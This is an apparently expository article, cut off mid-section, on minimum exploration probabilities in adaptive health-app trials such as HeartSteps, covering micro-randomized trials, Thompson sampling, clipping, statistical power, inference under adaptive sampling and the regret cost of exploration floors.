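# Minimum exploration probabilities in adaptive health interventions, and whether AI agents that influence people should keep them

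## How adaptive health interventions randomize people, and what a floor is

An exploration floor is the lowest probability that an adaptive algorithm may give to any permitted option. Researchers use floors in trials of health apps that decide, several times a day, whether to prompt a person to go for a walk, take a medicine or fill in a diary. The algorithm learns from what people do after each prompt, and without a floor it tends to settle on prompting almost always or almost never. With a floor, it still chooses the option that currently looks worse with at least a set probability, such as 1 in 10 or 1 in 5. The idea comes from statistics and behavioral medicine. AI agents now coach, persuade and prompt people too, so somebody has to decide whether those agents should also keep a floor.

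### The parts of an adaptive intervention

A just-in-time adaptive intervention (JITAI) is support, usually by phone, whose timing and content follow rules based on the person's current state. Qian, Walton and colleagues (2021) describe its parts in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*. A *decision point* is a moment at which the system chooses among a set of options, which often includes doing nothing. A *decision rule* bases that choice on *tailoring variables*, such as the person's location, the weather or the steps they took in the past half hour. The *proximal outcome* is the short-term result that the designers hope to change. The *distal outcome* is the long-term health goal, which can't be measured several times a day.

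HeartSteps, for example, is a phone app with a wristband step counter, designed to get sedentary adults to walk more. The app could show a suggestion on the phone's lock screen, worded to fit the time of day, the weather and the person's location. The team first planned a decision point for every minute of the waking day, but earlier data on working people showed that step counts varied most around five times: the morning commute, lunch, mid-afternoon, the evening commute and after dinner. The team used these as the decision points, and each participant set the exact clock times.

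The team chose the number of steps in the 30 minutes after each decision point as the proximal outcome. Five or even fifteen minutes would have left people too little time to act on a suggestion, while over a whole hour, ordinary variation in activity would have obscured the effect of a minute's stretching.

That number is only a stand-in for health. Someone who walks at lunch because of a prompt may walk less in the evening, so the proximal outcome improves while the distal one doesn't change. Prompts also interrupt people, and if they come too often or at bad times, people stop noticing them (habituation) or give up on the app. So a designer needs to know in which situations a prompt helps enough to justify the interruption.

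### Randomizing one person hundreds of times

An ordinary randomized controlled trial is poorly suited to that question because it assigns each person once, to the app or to a comparison, and shows only whether the whole package worked on average. In *Micro-Randomized Trials*, Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues proposed the micro-randomized trial (MRT), which randomizes each person again at every decision point, often hundreds of times over a study.

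The first HeartSteps trial, HeartSteps V1, ran for 42 days with 37 sedentary adults and had five decision points a day, or 210 per person. At each one, the app chose at random among a walking suggestion (probability 0.3), an "anti-sedentary" suggestion to stand up or stretch (0.3), and no suggestion (0.4). These probabilities stayed constant throughout the trial. A participant who was available at every decision point could expect about 63 walking suggestions, 63 anti-sedentary suggestions, and no suggestion at the other 84. Published accounts of the probabilities differ slightly. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) gives a constant probability of 0.30 for sending an activity suggestion, which matches the walking suggestion alone, since the probability of receiving either kind of suggestion was 0.6.

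The 0.6 came from a guess about how much interruption people would tolerate. A 50–50 split gives a trial the most power, meaning the best chance of detecting a real effect. But the team thought two suggestions a day was about right, so it planned to send them with probability 0.4. In pilot testing, people missed roughly one suggestion a day because their phones were in bags or coat pockets, so the team raised the rate to three a day, hoping people would see two. BariFit, a similar trial for people who had had weight-loss surgery, aimed for about one and a half activity suggestions a day and sent nothing with probability 0.7.

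The basic analysis compares two averages. Write *A<sub>t</sub>* = 1 if the app sent a suggestion at decision point *t*, and *Y<sub>t+1</sub>* for the outcome that followed. Write *I<sub>t</sub>* = 1 if the person was *available*, meaning that intervening at that moment was feasible and ethical. Liao, Klasnja and colleagues (2015), in *Micro-Randomized Trials in mHealth*, show that the effect of a suggestion at time *t* is then

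β(*t*) = E[*Y<sub>t+1</sub>* | *I<sub>t</sub>* = 1, *A<sub>t</sub>* = 1] − E[*Y<sub>t+1</sub>* | *I<sub>t</sub>* = 1, *A<sub>t</sub>* = 0].

The effect of a suggestion is the average step count after a suggestion minus the average without one, among people who could have received it. This difference is causal because suggestions were assigned to moments at random, so the moments with and without a suggestion are similar on average in weather, mood and how busy people were.

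They also share the same people, so the trial can be small. For HeartSteps, Klasnja and colleagues calculated that 43 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, even if people were available only half the time. If they were available 70% of the time, 33 participants would be enough.

On average, a suggestion raised the step count over the next 30 minutes by about 14%, with a 95% interval that just included zero. When Qian and colleagues let the effect change by a constant amount each day (on a logarithmic scale), they estimated that it fell from 66% on the first day to 16% by the middle of the trial.

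The estimate also depends on the trial's schedule. An MRT measures the effect of departing from its own schedule at one decision point, and the result may not apply at a different sending rate. For example, one more prompt may have a large effect on people who are prompted every other day but none on people who are prompted four times a day, because they have stopped paying attention.

The decisions in an MRT also have to recur often. Bidargaddi, Schrader and colleagues (2020), in *Designing m-Health interventions for precision mental health support*, describe an MRT with 1,255 users of a well-being app over 89 days, a setting that suits the method. They advise against MRTs for interventions that only make sense around a rare event, such as a suicide attempt, unless the trial has a very large number of participants.

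### From fixed probabilities to learned ones

The drawback of a constant probability is that participants don't benefit from what their own data show. If the data suggest by the fourth week that prompts on the evening commute achieve nothing, participants still get those prompts at the same rate until the trial ends, and the finding helps only people who use the next version of the app.

Newer trials let the probabilities change. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes one such trial, LowSalt4Life 2, which tests an app for people with high blood pressure. When a participant in the adaptive arm arrives at a grocery store or restaurant, the app may send a reminder. For the first two months, it does so with a fixed probability of 80%. After that, an algorithm sets the probabilities for half of the arm. At two months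 and again at four, it uses the accumulated data to estimate in which contexts a notification gets the participant to open the app within 30 minutes, and it resets the sending probabilities accordingly.

The learning component is a *contextual bandit*, an algorithm that picks an option based on the current context, observes the reward and updates its estimates. The reward is the proximal outcome or a proxy for it. In LowSalt4Life 2, the reward is opening the app, because no sensor can detect whether someone chose a lower-salt food. Any such algorithm has to divide its choices between exploitation, which means choosing the option that looks best so far, and exploration, which means trying another option in case the early data were misleading.

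According to Gonzalez and colleagues, digital health trials most often divide them using *Thompson sampling*, which chooses each option with the probability, on current evidence, that it is the best one. If the data so far make it 70% likely that sending beats not sending, the app sends with probability 0.7.

Suppose a participant goes for a walk after half of all suggestions, and after 30% of decision points when the phone sends nothing. The algorithm isn't given these rates. It starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible for both options, then counts the successes and failures for each. *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* (Švihrová, Dei Rossi and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard update rule. After *a* successes and *b* failures, a Beta(*a* + 1, *b* + 1) distribution describes how plausible each success rate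 is for that option. The probability of sending a suggestion is the chance that a random draw from the "send" distribution is higher than one from the "nothing" distribution. The algorithm in this example recalculates that probability only four times, to keep the table short.

| Decision points so far | Walks after a suggestion | Walks after nothing | Probability of sending next |
|---|---|---|---|
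| 0 | – | – | 0.50 |
| 20 | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.81 |
| 40 | 13 of 26 | 4 of 14 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 40 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 0.94 |
| 210 | 92 of 184 | 8 of 26 | 0.97 |

Sending is better for this person, so the algorithm is working as intended when the probability drifts toward 1. But the third column shows that it sent nothing at only 6 of the last 110 decision points, about once every four days, so it has almost stopped gathering evidence about how much difference a suggestion makes. If the participant took up running in week five and no longer needed prompts, the algorithm would have very few decision points without a suggestion from which to detect the change.

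The same drift appears when the outcome is a step count. If the estimated effect of a suggestion in the present context is *m*, with posterior standard deviation *s*, Thompson sampling sends the suggestion with probability Φ(*m*/*s*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An estimate one standard deviation above zero gives 0.84, two give 0.98, and three give 0.999. More data shrink *s*, so unless the true effect is zero, *m*/*s* moves further from zero and the probability approaches 0 or 1. In a contextual bandit this happens separately for each kind of situation, so the app may end up almost always prompting at lunch in the office and almost never at home on a wet evening. In *Action Centered Contextual Bandits*, Greenewald, Tewari and colleagues (2017) expect that in most states, a standard bandit in a health app will eventually have a nearly 100% chance of sending or of not sending.

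When the true effect was zero in the simulations of *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2025), the probability kept changing instead of settling at 0.5. Across repeated runs, it stayed roughly uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 however large the sample grew. On that pattern, about one run in ten would at any given moment have a probability above 0.95 or below 0.05 even though the two options do equally well, so a probability close to 1 is weaker evidence of a real difference than it looks.

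### Clipping, and the options it applies to

A floor stops the drift by *clipping*. The algorithm computes its probability *p* as before, and a one-line function then moves any value outside a set range to the nearest end of that range:

clip(*p*) = min(*p*<sub>max</sub>, max(*p*, *p*<sub>min</sub>)).

Clipping with *p*<sub>min</sub> = 0.2 and *p*<sub>max</sub> = 0.8 changes a *p* of 0.97 to 0.8 and a *p* of 0.03 to 0.2, and leaves a *p* of 0.6 unchanged. For the invented participant, clipping to this range would have produced about 22 silent decision points among the last 110, compared with 6 under the unclipped algorithm.

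With two options, a floor on one also sets a ceiling on the other, because the probabilities add up to 1. The two floors can differ. In HeartSteps V2, the successor trial, sending a suggestion had a floor of 0.1 and sending nothing had a floor of 0.2, so the probability of sending a suggestion stayed between 0.1 and 0.8. The floor on suggestions means people are sometimes interrupted when current evidence suggests it won't help them, while the floor on sending nothing means they are sometimes left alone even when suggestions appear to work.

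With more options, a given floor leaves less probability for the best one. MiWaves, a trial of an app for reducing cannabis use, randomized people among seven options: no message and six kinds of message (Lin and Qian, 2026, *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome*). If each option had a floor of 0.1, the best could never get a probability above 0.4. A floor of 0.2 would be impossible, because the seven minimums would add up to 1.4. Greenewald and colleagues avoid this problem by clipping only the probability of sending any message at all. They reason that an interruption matters more to the user than its wording. The probability of a particular message may therefore fall to zero, while "some message" and "no message" both keep their minimum.

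HeartSteps did not randomize when the phone's sensors suggested that a participant was in a moving vehicle. The app did nothing, with probability 1, so the floor did not apply. The same held if the participant was already walking, had finished a bout of activity in the past 90 seconds, or had switched suggestions off, which they could do for 1, 2, 4 or 8 hours at a time. These are the moments when *I<sub>t</sub>* = 0 in the formula above. Lin and Qian likewise impose *positivity*, the statistical requirement that every option have a nonzero chance, only at decision points where the person is available.

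A floor thus applies only to permitted options. Safety rules and the participant's own settings first determine which options those are. Researchers learn nothing about prompting drivers from a trial that never prompts them, and any JITAI built from its data can only withhold prompts from drivers. In the case of driving, hardly anyone would object. The more serious risk is permitting an option that should have been excluded. With five decision points a day and a floor of 0.1, participants will get that option about every other day, whatever the algorithm has learned about it.

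Availability also changes during a trial. People the app helps may already be walking at a decision point, and people it annoys may keep it muted. The people available in week six may differ from those available in week one, so Klasnja and colleagues recommend estimating how such effects change over time.

Designers use a floor for up to three purposes. The first is to keep effects measurable. In planning HeartSteps V2, Liao and colleagues noted that some standard analyses become unstable when selection probabilities are close to 0 or 1, and they clipped the probabilities so that other researchers could use the data after the trial. The second is to keep the algorithm learning as people change, so that it doesn't settle on a policy that suited only the first few weeks. The fading effect in HeartSteps V1 had shown Liao and colleagues how quickly such a policy could become outdated. The third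 is to prevent the algorithm from choosing one option nearly all the time. Greenewald and colleagues explained this through the user's experience: people disengage if they get too few prompts and feel overwhelmed or stop responding if they get too many, and an app that always does the same thing doesn't adjust to changes in their routines. Each purpose may require a different floor. People choose *p*<sub>min</sub> and *p*<sub>max</sub> in advance, based on their knowledge of the field, rather than having the algorithm learn them from the data, and they may choose different values for different parts of the same app.

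## Statistical theory: what a floor makes measurable

Suppose an algorithm has stopped sending walking suggestions to people who are at home on wet evenings. The trial's data then include many such evenings, but none on which a suggestion was sent. An analyst could still estimate the effect of a suggestion from dry evenings at home and wet afternoons at the office, but only by assuming that rain changes the effect equally in both places, which the data can't be used to test. Positivity, the condition that every option keeps a nonzero chance in every relevant context, removes the need for this assumption because a large enough trial can then compare the options directly in each context.

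*Off-policy evaluation* depends on positivity too. It means estimating how a different decision rule would have done, from data that the old rule collected. Say a team wonders whether it should prompt only in dry weather. It can keep the decision points at which the app happened to do what the dry-weather rule would have done, and divide each outcome by the probability *p<sub>t</sub>* that the app had given to that choice:

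estimated value = (1/*n*) × Σ *M<sub>t</sub>* *Y<sub>t+1</sub>* / *p<sub>t</sub>*,

where *M<sub>t</sub>* is 1 if the app's choice matched the new rule and 0 if it didn't. A choice with a probability of 0.2 turns up one time in five, so its outcome counts five times, to make up for the four occasions when the app did something else. A choice with a probability of zero never turns up, and no weight can make up for that.

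This works for one decision at a time. To evaluate a whole day of five decisions, an analyst has to multiply the five probabilities. If the new rule always picks the option that the algorithm chooses with only the floor probability of 0.1, one day in 100,000 will match it, compared with one in 32 under 50:50 randomization. So the usual floors let researchers measure the effect of changing a single decision, but they are far too low for comparing long sequences of decisions without extra modeling.

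Researchers have to make these design decisions before a trial starts. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, call such decisions a "one-way door", because altering the algorithm during a preregistered trial would jeopardize the trial's validity. They list off-policy evaluation and causal analysis among the reasons to keep probabilities away from 0 and 1.

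### Why rare options give noisy estimates

A nonzero chance is enough in principle, but a very small one may be useless in practice. Suppose an app makes *n* decisions and sends a prompt each time with probability *p*. It collects about *np* outcomes after a prompt and *n*(1 − *p*) without one. If individual outcomes have variance σ², the variance of the difference between the two averages is roughly

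σ²/(*np*) + σ²/(*n*(1 − *p*)) = σ² / (*n* × *p*(1 − *p*)).

Each decision therefore contributes information in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at *p* = 0.5. A study needs 0.25 / (*p*(1 − *p*)) times as much data as it would with a 50:50 split.

| Probability of the rarer option | *p*(1 − *p*) | Data needed, relative to 50:50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 1.6 |
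| 0.1 | 0.09 | 2.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 5.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 25 |

Moderate departures from 50:50 randomization only slightly increase the data a study needs. HeartSteps V1 sent some kind of suggestion with probability 0.6, which raised the requirement by only 4%. The requirement rises steeply below about 0.1, where *p*(1 − *p*) is almost equal to *p* and halving the probability nearly doubles the data needed. For an adaptive trial, these figures describe the worst case, in which the algorithm stays at its floor throughout. An algorithm whose probabilities are still closer to 50:50 in many contexts will produce more information.

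The weights in off-policy evaluation lead to the same result. To estimate the effect of a prompt, an analyst can score each decision as *Y*/*p* if the app sent a prompt and −*Y*/(1 − *p*) if it didn't, then average the scores. If outcomes average zero and have variance σ² under both options, the variance of one score is

*p* × σ²/*p*² + (1 − *p*) × σ²/(1 − *p*)² = σ² / (*p*(1 − *p*)).

At *p* = 0.01, one afternoon when a prompted person happened to walk to the station counts a hundred times. The weights multiply the person's ordinary walking as well as whatever the prompt added, which makes the raw weighted estimate even noisier. To reduce this noise, analysts usually subtract a prediction of the person's ordinary step count before applying the weights.

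### How large a floor a trial needs

In *Power Constrained Bandits*, Yao, Brunskill and colleagues (2021) derived a formula for the floor from this calculation. They wanted the algorithm to personalize freely as long as researchers could still test, at the end of the trial, whether the intervention had any effect.

Their estimator is a regression with two parts. The first predicts the outcome from the person's history, ignoring what the app did. The second is the treatment effect multiplied by *A* − *p*, where *A* is 1 if the app intervened and 0 if it didn't. When *p* = 0.8, *A* − *p* is 0.2 with an intervention and −0.8 without one, so it averages zero whatever the person's history (0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0). With this *centering*, an error in the first part, such as a wrong model of the person's ordinary pattern of walking, is multiplied by a term that averages zero, so the estimated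 effect stays unbiased in large samples. The regression also weights each decision by 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)), so that decisions close to 50:50 don't dominate the estimate.

Theorem 2 gives the smallest workable floor for a trial with *N* people:

*p*<sub>min</sub> = (1 − √(1 − 4*D*)) / 2, where *D* = (noise variance × *c*) / (*N* × summed squared effect).

The "summed squared effect" is the intervention's squared effect added up over one person's decisions, on average. The constant *c* depends on the error rate and power the researchers want. For a single constant effect, with a 5% false positive rate and 80% power, *c* is about (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.85. The formula comes from setting the information in the trial equal to the amount the test needs, which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*) = *D*. This equation has two solutions, the floor *p*<sub>min</sub> and a ceiling at 1 − *p*<sub>min</sub>.

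Theorem 2 covers a trial that keeps its probability fixed at the floor or the ceiling. Theorem 3 extends the guarantee to every rule that keeps the probability between them. In the limit of many participants, the power will be at least as high as planned, even if an adversary picks the probabilities to make it as low as possible. This is because *p*(1 − *p*) is smallest at the ends of the range, so any probability in between can only add information. A team can therefore use any learning algorithm and clip its output to the range.

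Suppose a trial has 140 decisions per person, as in Oralytics, a toothbrushing app that may send messages twice a day for ten weeks. Suppose also that each message improves the outcome by a tenth of a standard deviation, the effect size the HeartSteps team planned for. The summed squared effect is 140 × 0.1² = 1.4. With 50 people, *D* = 7.85/(50 × 1.4) = 0.112, and the floor is about 0.13.

| People in the trial | Floor if the effect is 0.1 standard deviations | Floor if the effect is 0.05 |
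|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.34 | impossible |
| 50 | 0.13 | impossible |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| 200 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

"Impossible" means that *D* is greater than 0.25. The square root then has no real value, and even a 50:50 trial, where *p*(1 − *p*) reaches its maximum of 0.25, would be too weak. This happens with fewer than 23 people for the larger effect and fewer than 90 for the smaller one.

The table also shows how much the required floor depends on the team's guess about the effect size. A team that expects an effect of 0.1 and recruits 100 people would set the floor at 0.06. If the true effect were 0.05 and the algorithm spent the trial at its floor, the power would be about 29% instead of the planned 80%. Availability also matters, because moments when the app can't intervene add no information about the effect. If the 50 people in the first example were available only 70% of the time,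 the floor would have to be 0.20.

Yao and colleagues' guarantee requires several assumptions. The researchers must correctly model how the effect varies with context, and use the right values for its size and for the noise. The leftover noise must average zero and have the same variance whatever the history and whichever option the app chose. The model of ordinary behavior must also be correct. Centering keeps the estimate unbiased when that model is wrong, but the misfit acts as additional noise and lowers the power. If the model were typically off by half a standard deviation, the noise variance would effectively rise by a quarter, and the floor in the 50-person example would have to rise from 0.13 to about 0.17.

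The formula also gives a floor only for the analysis the team specifies. A test that lets the effect vary with context through three features has a *c* of about 10.9, which raises the same floor to 0.19. If wet evenings make up a tenth of all decisions, testing the effect on those evenings alone would require ten times as many people at the same floor. Yao and colleagues recommend calculating a floor for each planned analysis and using the highest. That doesn't help with questions nobody has thought of yet, so a team that wants to share its data has reason to set its floor above the calculated minimum.

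### Why ordinary confidence intervals fail when the algorithm learns

Yao and colleagues run the algorithm separately for each person, so one participant's record is independent of another's. This is impractical for many health apps because a single person's data are so noisy. Designers often pool everyone's data instead, and what happened to one participant then affects what the app does to the next. Even within a single sequence of decisions, past outcomes affect which data the algorithm collects later. Standard formulas for confidence intervals don't account for either kind of dependence.

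*Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) shows that even mild adaptation can bias an option's average. In its example, an experiment assigns two equally good options 50:50 for the first half, then gives the one with the better average so far 90% of the second half. Each option's final average is biased downward. An option that does well by chance in the first half gets many more observations, which pull its average back toward the true value, while one that does badly by chance gets few, so less of its error is corrected. The bias is about a sixth of the estimate's standard deviation, however large the experiment is.

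Dividing by the assignment probabilities removes this bias, but the precision of the estimate then depends on which option happened to do better in the first half. If the option of interest did better, its later observations have a weight of 1/0.9, and the estimate is fairly precise. If it did worse, they have a weight of 1/0.1, and the standard deviation of the estimate is nearly twice as large. Over many repetitions, the errors therefore follow a mixture of a narrow and a wide bell curve, with more extreme values than a normal distribution of the same overall spread. The experiment had a floor of 0.1 throughout, and Hadad and colleagues point out that a positive lower bound on the probabilities doesn't solve this problem.

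Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020), in *Inference for Batched Bandits*, proved a related result for algorithms that update after each batch of participants. When one option is better, a clipped algorithm eventually settles on it, and the ordinary difference in averages has a normal distribution in large samples. When the two options are equally good, the algorithm's probabilities vary from one run of the trial to the next, as the Thompson sampling probabilities did in the simulations with no true effect, and the difference in averages isn't normally distributed even with clipping. A significance test is meant to limit false positives when there is no effect, but analysts who use the ordinary test on such data will get them more often than the nominal 5% of the time.

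Several methods correct for this. Zhang, Janson and Murphy analyze each batch separately, which works because the probability doesn't change within a batch, and then combine the results. Hadad and colleagues give less weight to periods in which the option of interest was rare. This introduces a small bias that vanishes in large samples, but it makes the spread of the estimate predictable. *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data* (2021) weights each observation by the square root of the ratio of a probability fixed in advance to the one the algorithm used. If the fixed value is 0.5 and the algorithm used 0.1, the weight is √5, or about 2.2. The variance depends on the squared weight times the probability the algorithm used, here 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. This product always equals the fixed probability, so the variance doesn't depend on which probability the algorithm happened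 to use.

These corrections differ in how they use minimum probabilities. The method of Hadad and colleagues allows an option's probability to shrink toward zero, as long as the algorithm keeps choosing the option often enough for the weighted amount of data to grow without limit. If an algorithm tries an option a few times and then never again, it fails that condition, and no reweighting can correct the estimate.

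Inference needs stronger conditions when the algorithm pools data across people. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2022), in *Statistical Inference After Adaptive Sampling for Longitudinal Data*, treat the algorithm's estimates as an additional source of error. If the first few weeks of pooled data are misleading by chance, everybody's later treatment shifts in the same direction, so 500 participants provide fewer than 500 independent pieces of evidence. The paper's *adaptive sandwich* variance adds a term for this error to the standard formula. The proof requires a constant floor because it divides by the probabilities the algorithm used, to compare them with those it would have used after learning from an unlimited number of people. It also requires the probabilities to change smoothly as the algorithm's estimates change.

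They tested the correction in simulated trials with 50 decisions per person and probabilities clipped to between 0.1 and 0.9. People's outcomes depended on how many prompts they had recently received, but neither the algorithm nor the analysis took this into account. For trials with 500 people, the table gives the share of 95% intervals that contained the value they were meant to capture. "Steepness" is how sharply the algorithm reacts to its estimate of the effect.

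| Steepness | Influence of recent prompts | Ordinary formula | Adaptive sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 93.3% | 95.5% |
| 5 | 1 | 73.1% | 95.7% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 85.8% | 94.7% |
| 5 | 5 | 45.9% | 95.3% |

The floor was the same in every row, but coverage with the ordinary formula ranged from nearly right to below 50%. More participants didn't help. In the hardest setting, coverage fell from 54.9% with 50 people to 45.9% with 500. The corrected formula's coverage was somewhat low in small samples, at 90.9% in that setting with 50 people. A floor of 0.1 was thus enough for valid intervals from a few hundred people, but only with the corrected formula.

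### Smooth allocation and repeatable results

The smoothness requirement also matters for replication, a more basic concern than the width of an interval. In *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions*, Zhang, Closser and colleagues (2024) asked whether two teams would reach similar conclusions if they ran the same trial with the same algorithm and new participants from the same population. With some common algorithms, the teams wouldn't, no matter how many people they recruited.

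Their simplest example has two rounds. A prompt has no effect in the first round and lowers the outcome by 0.25 in the second, because people have grown tired of it. The app prompts half the participants in round one. In round two it uses *ε-greedy*, which gives the option that has looked better so far the highest allowed probability and the other the floor. Because prompts have no effect in round one, chance alone decides which option looks better.

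Suppose the floor is 0.1. If prompts happened to look better in round one, 90% of people get one in round two, and the average outcome over both rounds is −0.1125. If they looked worse, 10% do, and the average is −0.0125. Across many repetitions of the trial the mean is −0.0625, but no single large trial comes out near that value. Even with a million participants, ε-greedy would turn the tiny random difference from round one into a prompt probability of 0.9 or 0.1. A higher floor brings the two results closer (at 0.2 they are −0.1 and −0.025), but they are equal only when the floor is 0.5.

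Thompson sampling has the same weakness. When there is no true effect, the estimated effect *m* and its uncertainty *s* shrink together as data accumulate, so their ratio, which sets the probability, never settles on one value. Clipping changes the probability only in trials where it would otherwise be near 0 or 1.

A smooth alternative is *Boltzmann sampling*, which Zhang, Closser and colleagues write with the floor built in:

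*p* = *p*<sub>min</sub> + (1 − 2*p*<sub>min</sub>) / (1 + exp(−*k* × *m*)).

Here *k* is a fixed steepness. The probability depends on the size of the estimated effect, not on its uncertainty. If one team's round-one estimate is 0.02 and another's is −0.02, both apps will prompt close to half of their participants in round two, and the two trials will agree. As the number of participants grows, both estimates approach zero and both probabilities approach 0.5. But if *k* is very large, the curve is almost a step and the old problem returns. The formula also approaches its limits gradually, whereas ordinary clipping has a sharp corner at each end of the range. This matters because one of the paper's theorems requires a function without corners.

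The paper proves that an estimate can settle on the right value as the number of people *n* grows even if the floor shrinks, provided that *p*<sub>min</sub> × *n* still goes to infinity and the algorithm's probabilities become repeatable fast enough. For ordinary bell-curve confidence intervals, the floor has to stay constant. In the first result, *p*<sub>min</sub> is a lower bound on the product of the probabilities over all of a person's decisions, which makes the condition stricter than it sounds. With 140 decisions and a floor of 0.1 at each, that product could be as low as 10<sup>−140</sup>, so simulations are a better guide than the theorem for trials of realistic size.

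In simulated trials with 50 decisions per person, standard 95% intervals for the average outcome under ε-greedy contained the true value 61% of the time with 100 people and only 23% with 1,000. Under Boltzmann sampling with the adaptive sandwich formula, the figures were 97.7% and 95.5%. Boltzmann sampling gave more repeatable results but a worse average outcome than ε-greedy (0.21 compared with 0.46 with 1,000 people). Constant 50:50 randomization gave 0.05. In a second simulation, based on pilot data from Oralytics, both algorithms gave accurate intervals and nearly equal brushing scores (94.0 and 94.1). The inaccuracy of intervals under ε-greedy and the loss in outcomes under Boltzmann sampling therefore vary a great deal between settings, and a team can't know beforehand how large either will be in its own. That favors a smooth function like Boltzmann sampling when the main purpose is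 evidence, and makes the choice harder when participants have a lot to gain from faster learning.

### How far newer estimators can replace a floor

If better statistical methods can handle extreme probabilities, perhaps researchers could use a much lower floor or none at all. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 bear on this.

Cha and Cha (2025) designed an estimator for micro-randomized trials with yes-or-no outcomes and treatment probabilities such as 0.1 or 0.9. It combines inverse-probability weights with a prediction of the outcome and caps the largest weights. In simulations it was up to twice as efficient as weighting alone, but only 5–10% more efficient than an existing estimator that already used predictions. By the *p*(1 − *p*) calculation, a 10% gain in efficiency would let a team lower its floor from 0.1 to about 0.09, and even a doubling would lower it only to about 0.05. Capping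 the weights adds some bias, and the method still assumes positivity.

Other work replaces the constant floor with one that shrinks during the trial. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) simulated 200 decisions, the first 50 at 50:50. After that, the apparently worse option got a probability of 1/√*t* at decision *t*, which falls from 0.14 to 0.07. Confidence intervals remained valid at this rate and gradually lost coverage when the probability fell faster. *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (2026) shows that trying each option on the order of *N*<sup>2/3</sup> times in *N* decisions is enough for the best balance between accurate estimates and lost reward under its criterion. This amounts to a floor that shrinks like 1/*N*<sup>1/3</sup>. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026) also allows probabilities to decay, at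 a different rate for each option, even when the algorithm has the wrong model of the reward. The decay has to follow a predictable course, and the condition is simpler to state when the probabilities stay above a fixed minimum.

A confidence interval can be valid but too wide to be useful. A trial with 100 people and 140 decisions each has 14,000 decisions. Under a 1/√*t* schedule, the less favored option would be chosen only about 240 times, whereas a constant floor of 0.1 guarantees about 1,400. The standard error of the estimated effect would be about 0.065 standard deviations under the schedule and at most 0.028 with the floor. The trial would almost certainly detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations with the constant floor, but would probably miss it under the 1/√*t* schedule.

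Some methods can handle a probability of exactly zero. *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (2025) covers designs such as explore-then-commit, which tries every option for a set period and then uses only the apparent winner. Reweighting can't help there, since the loser has no later observations to weight. The method instead simulates the whole experiment many times under a possible value for an option's average outcome, and keeps that value if the real result looks typical of the simulated ones. Analysts can then use the winner's later data while accounting for how it was selected, though the method can't supply later data on the loser.

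For off-policy evaluation, *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) uses a fitted simulator to estimate how any adaptive algorithm would have performed, provided the algorithm that collected the data explored enough. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) estimates how much a better decision rule would gain over a baseline, and finds that the estimates are more stable when the baseline is randomized. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) notes that its conditions, like those of Hadad and colleagues, exclude some bandit algorithms.

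These methods weaken the case for keeping the floor at one particular number throughout a trial, but they don't help much with effects that change. Under a 1/√*t* schedule, half of the observations on the less favored option fall in the first quarter of the trial. If the effect fades as quickly as it did in HeartSteps V1, most of the evidence will be about an effect that people no longer experience. With a constant floor, the last week provides at least as much evidence about the rarer option as an equal number of decisions made at the floor in any earlier week.

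## What a floor costs: regret bounds and simulations

A floor provides extra data by giving some people the option that currently looks worse. Often that option is worse, so those people lose something. The usual measure of their loss is *regret*, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option.

### Regret against two kinds of oracle

The invented participant in the Thompson sampling example walked after half of all suggestions and after 30% of silent decision points. Each silent decision point therefore costs this person 0.2 walks on average. A decision-maker who knew this would always send a suggestion. With a floor on sending nothing, even this perfectly informed decision-maker must sometimes stay silent, and the loss is

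floor × gap between the options × number of decisions.

With a floor of 0.2 and a gap of 0.2, the loss over the 210 decision points of a HeartSteps-length trial is 0.2 × 0.2 × 210 = 8.4 walks, out of the 105 the person would have taken. Over a year with five decisions a day, the loss is 73 walks. If the gap varies with context, the formula uses the average gap. With more than two options, each inferior option adds its own floor times its gap to the loss at each decision point.

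This loss grows linearly while the floor is in place. An unclipped algorithm also makes mistakes, but less often as it learns. Theorists can often prove that its regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of decisions, so four times as many decisions lead to at most about twice the regret.

Since no algorithm with a floor can avoid the linear loss, papers often use a different benchmark, the *clipped oracle*. This is an ideal decision-maker that knows the best option but must respect the floor. In the example, the clipped oracle also gives up 8.4 walks, so an algorithm that matches it has zero regret against it. Regret against the clipped oracle is a fair test of how well an algorithm learns under a given floor, but it leaves out the loss caused by the floor itself. An algorithm can be "optimal" in this sense while its users lose a fixed share of the benefit every day.

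With two options, a 50:50 coin flip loses half the gap between them at each decision, on average. The clipped oracle, which personalizes perfectly under a floor *p*<sub>min</sub>, loses *p*<sub>min</sub> times the gap. It therefore keeps a fraction 1 − 2*p*<sub>min</sub> of the improvement over coin flipping that an unrestricted oracle would achieve. That is 80% for a floor of 0.1, 60% for 0.2, and 40% for 0.3.

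### Adding a floor to an existing algorithm

A team may already have an algorithm that works well and a proof that its regret stays below some bound *R*(*T*) after *T* decisions. Clipping can invalidate the proof, which applies only when the algorithm learns from data produced by its own choices. Yao and colleagues showed that simple clipping is safe for several specific algorithms. For others, they designed two "wrappers", procedures that sit between the algorithm and the user.

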